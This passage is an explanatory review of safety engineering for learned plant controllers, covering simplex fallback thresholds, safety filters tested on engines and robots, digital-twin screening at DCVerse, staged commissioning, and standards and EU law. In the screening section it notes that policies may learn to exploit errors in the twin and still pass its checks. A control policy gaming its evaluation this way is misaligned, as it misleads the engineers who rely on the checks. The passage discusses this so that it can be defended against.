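The fallback works only from states in its recoverable region. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) illustrates this with a rover that has a maximum deceleration $a$ and needs a distance of $v^2/2a$ to stop from speed $v$. At 8 m/s and 2 m/s², that is 16 metres. If the monitor switches to the verified controller 15 metres from an obstacle, the rover will crash even though the controller works as designed.

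The monitor must therefore switch before the plant can leave the region. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common rule, which shrinks the region by the furthest the plant could move before the next check. In reactor B, where the region ends at 12 °C, suppose the policy could close the valve by as much as 10 points. The monitor must then switch at 9.8 °C if it checks every minute, but at 2.9 °C if it checks every five minutes, because the temperature could rise much further between checks. Thermometer error and valve delay lower both figures.

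A threshold that was right at commissioning can later be too high. After the fouling described earlier, a monitor still set to 9.8 °C would switch too late.

Switching early has a drawback too. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, note that a cautious estimate of the recoverable region limits how freely the learned controller can act. For a mobile robot, they calculated the region for current conditions and chose between several fallback controllers. They also warn that safety filters can cause chattering, or rapid changes of command. On a plant, chattering wears out valves. Simplex also needs a rule for returning control to the learned controller, because a monitor that switches back at the same threshold may alternate between the two controllers. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture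 to Enhance Safety* (2025) stresses that engineers have to design the switching rule for each system, so a rule that works on one column gives little assurance that it will work on another.

### Filters on real equipment

Bedei, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Engine Control*, tested a safety monitor on a single-cylinder engine that ignites its petrol mixture by compression. One unsuitable command can severely damage such an engine, and the team had to find its operating limits by experiment. The policy ran on a small separate computer and sent its commands to the engine's control unit, where a nearest-neighbour algorithm checked each one against stored data before it reached the engine. The policy learned to follow the requested load with a typical error of 0.1374 bar, comparable to that of published neural network controllers. This figure does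 not show how often the monitor made a mistake. This type of monitor avoids errors in physical equations but depends on its data covering the conditions that matter.

Barrier functions have also worked with a learned model on hardware. *Experimental demonstration of time-efficient auto-Calibration of a vehicle thermal management system* (Garg, Silvas and Willems, 2026) combined a barrier function with a Gaussian process to tune an electric car's heat pump on a test bench. The barrier limited how far each trial could move towards the system's safety limits. The tuned heat pump came within 2% of its best possible efficiency at every validation point, and calibration took 69% less time than the conventional method. Both this policy and the engine policy learned on the equipment itself, so the results show that filters can run in real time but not how well they protect a policy transferred from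 a simulator.

Robots provide more direct evidence about model error. In *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026), a filter whose model assumed a 96 kg robot ran on one that weighed 102 kg. The tests covered balancing on one leg, staying inside a workspace and avoiding obstacles. The results were less reassuring in *Constrained Whole-Body Tracking for Humanoid Robots* (2026), where a filter based on the robot's dynamics obeyed every limit in simulation with the least interference but allowed small violations during fast movements on the physical robot. The paper recommends combining this filter with a second one based only on the robot's geometry.

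Such errors can matter most when actuators have little spare capacity. *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems* (2026) designed a filter for a two-wheeled balancing robot from linear equations, then tested it in a nonlinear simulation. The filter completed all 16 cases with smooth commands, but only eight of the 16 cases in which the motors were under stress.

### Screening policies in a data-centre twin

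DCVerse, a platform from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, checks policies in a digital twin before they control cooling equipment. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, train many RL policies in the twin and store them with notes on the conditions each one suits. During operation, the system follows these steps:

1. Update the twin with the latest sensor data.
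2. Collect proposed actions from the stored policies.
3. Simulate each action in the twin and project any unsafe one onto the safe set.
4. Choose the best action, which an engineer may approve, change or replace with a conservative one.

The team built the twin from the layout and equipment of a working data centre and calibrated it with historical data. Its average error was 0.5% for the chilled-water return temperature, 2.89% for pump power and 1.86% for the whole cooling plant's power. Policies that controlled only the air handlers used 3.08% less energy than a rule-based controller, and those that also set the chilled-water temperature used 4.09% less. Both kinds of policy kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C, with humidity between 30% and 60%, throughout the evaluation.

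Zhang and colleagues measured these savings in the twin, so they are forecasts for the real data centre. Comparing two controllers in the same twin cancels some of its errors, but not those that depend on how each controller runs the equipment. The second type of policy chose colder water, which increased the chillers' power but reduced pumping. Its extra saving of one percentage point is therefore a small difference between larger effects and less than the twin's average error in total power.

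The screening is also open to common-cause failure, because it uses the same twin that the policies were trained on. If the twin underestimates a hot spot behind one server rack, training may favour policies that exploit the error, and those policies will pass the screening. A second model with different equations would give a more independent check, as would a few temperature sensors that the policy does not use. The engineer's approval helps only if it draws on information missing from the twin.

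### Commissioning in stages

Engineers can give a policy control gradually, so that each stage exposes certain faults while the consequences are still small.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-in-the-loop, with the real control computer and a simulated plant | Wrong units, late commands, lost messages, faulty handovers | Anything the simulator omits |
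| Shadow mode, with live readings and logged commands | Strange commands, missing or drifting sensor data | The plant's response to the policy |
| Advice to operators | Commands that experienced staff would reject | Operation without human review |
| Limited authority | Delays and oscillations near normal operation | Recovery from large upsets |
| Full authority | Performance across seasons and changes of feed | Events too rare to have occurred |

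Shadow mode can make a policy look better or worse than it is because the old controller keeps the plant near its usual state. The policy may look safe because its mistakes never affect the plant. It may look worse if, for example, it adds up past errors, because the sum can keep growing when its corrections are not applied.

Limited authority might mean letting the policy move a valve by up to 2 points either side of the PID controller's command. In the earlier example of the missing delay, growing oscillations would appear at this stage, but the limit would keep them small. The limit also means this stage can't test how the policy handles an emergency that needs a move of 8 points. Widening the limit is therefore a new test, even if the policy has not changed.

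A year of commissioning has a 10% chance of including an event that happens once in ten years. If the event occurred in shadow mode or during the advisory stage, the policy would not be in control. Engineers can cause mild faults on the plant, for example by disconnecting a spare sensor or stopping one of two pumps at low load. They can safely try severe faults only in the hardware-in-the-loop stage, where the simulator determines how the plant responds, so no stage tests the policy in full control of the real plant during a severe event.

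Independent protection therefore has to stay in place after commissioning. Control Global quotes ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura as saying the AI model "was never the only safety barrier". DEPLOY-RL likewise keeps a conventional controller in reserve.

After a change to the plant or policy, engineers should update the twin, rerun a fixed library of faults and past upsets, and recalculate the filter's limits and the region from which the fallback can recover the plant. They can then run the policy with limited authority until new data confirm the results. A replaced valve may need only a few days of this, but a retrained network could behave differently in any operating state, so engineers should repeat every stage.

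### Standards and law

IEC 61511, the process-industry standard derived from IEC 61508, sets requirements for the protective system and lets a plant use an ordinary control system that does not meet them. In return, under the 2016 edition, engineers may not assume that the control system's dangerous failures create demands on the protective system less often than $10^{-5}$ times an hour, or about once in 11 years. This limit would apply to a learned controller in such a system however many simulations it had completed successfully. With the interlock in the opening example, the lowest accident rate engineers could claim is about one in 2,600 years.

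The standard also addresses the stuck thermometer. Control and protection may not share a device whose failure would both create a demand on the protection and disable it, unless an analysis shows the overall risk is acceptable. Using AI inside the protective system is much harder to justify. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against AI-based fault correction in software at safety integrity levels 2 to 4.

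ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report on functional safety and AI, offers guidance without setting requirements. It distinguishes between AI that performs part of a safety function, AI that can affect one indirectly, and AI isolated enough to have no effect. A learned controller that can create demands on a safety function belongs in the second group. ISO and IEC have been developing a specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

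General Design Criterion 24 of the US nuclear rules requires protection systems to be separate from control systems. If a control component fails, the remaining protection system must still meet all its requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, the Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators (2024) jointly advise developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the system has, and to keep applying established safety engineering. The paper gives principles and does not approve any particular use.

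The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes AI as high-risk when it is a safety component in managing critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical production is not on that list, so a controller for a butadiene column would not qualify on this ground, although it might qualify under EU product-safety law.

A heating-network controller is harder to classify. The Act defines safety components to include those whose failure endangers people or property, which could cover a controller as well as an interlock. But its introductory text describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure and are not needed for it to function, which would exclude most ordinary controllers. An operator who relies on independent protection can argue more convincingly that the controller's failure alone endangers nobody.

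High-risk systems must meet requirements for risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and robustness, and the Act names backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety legislation.
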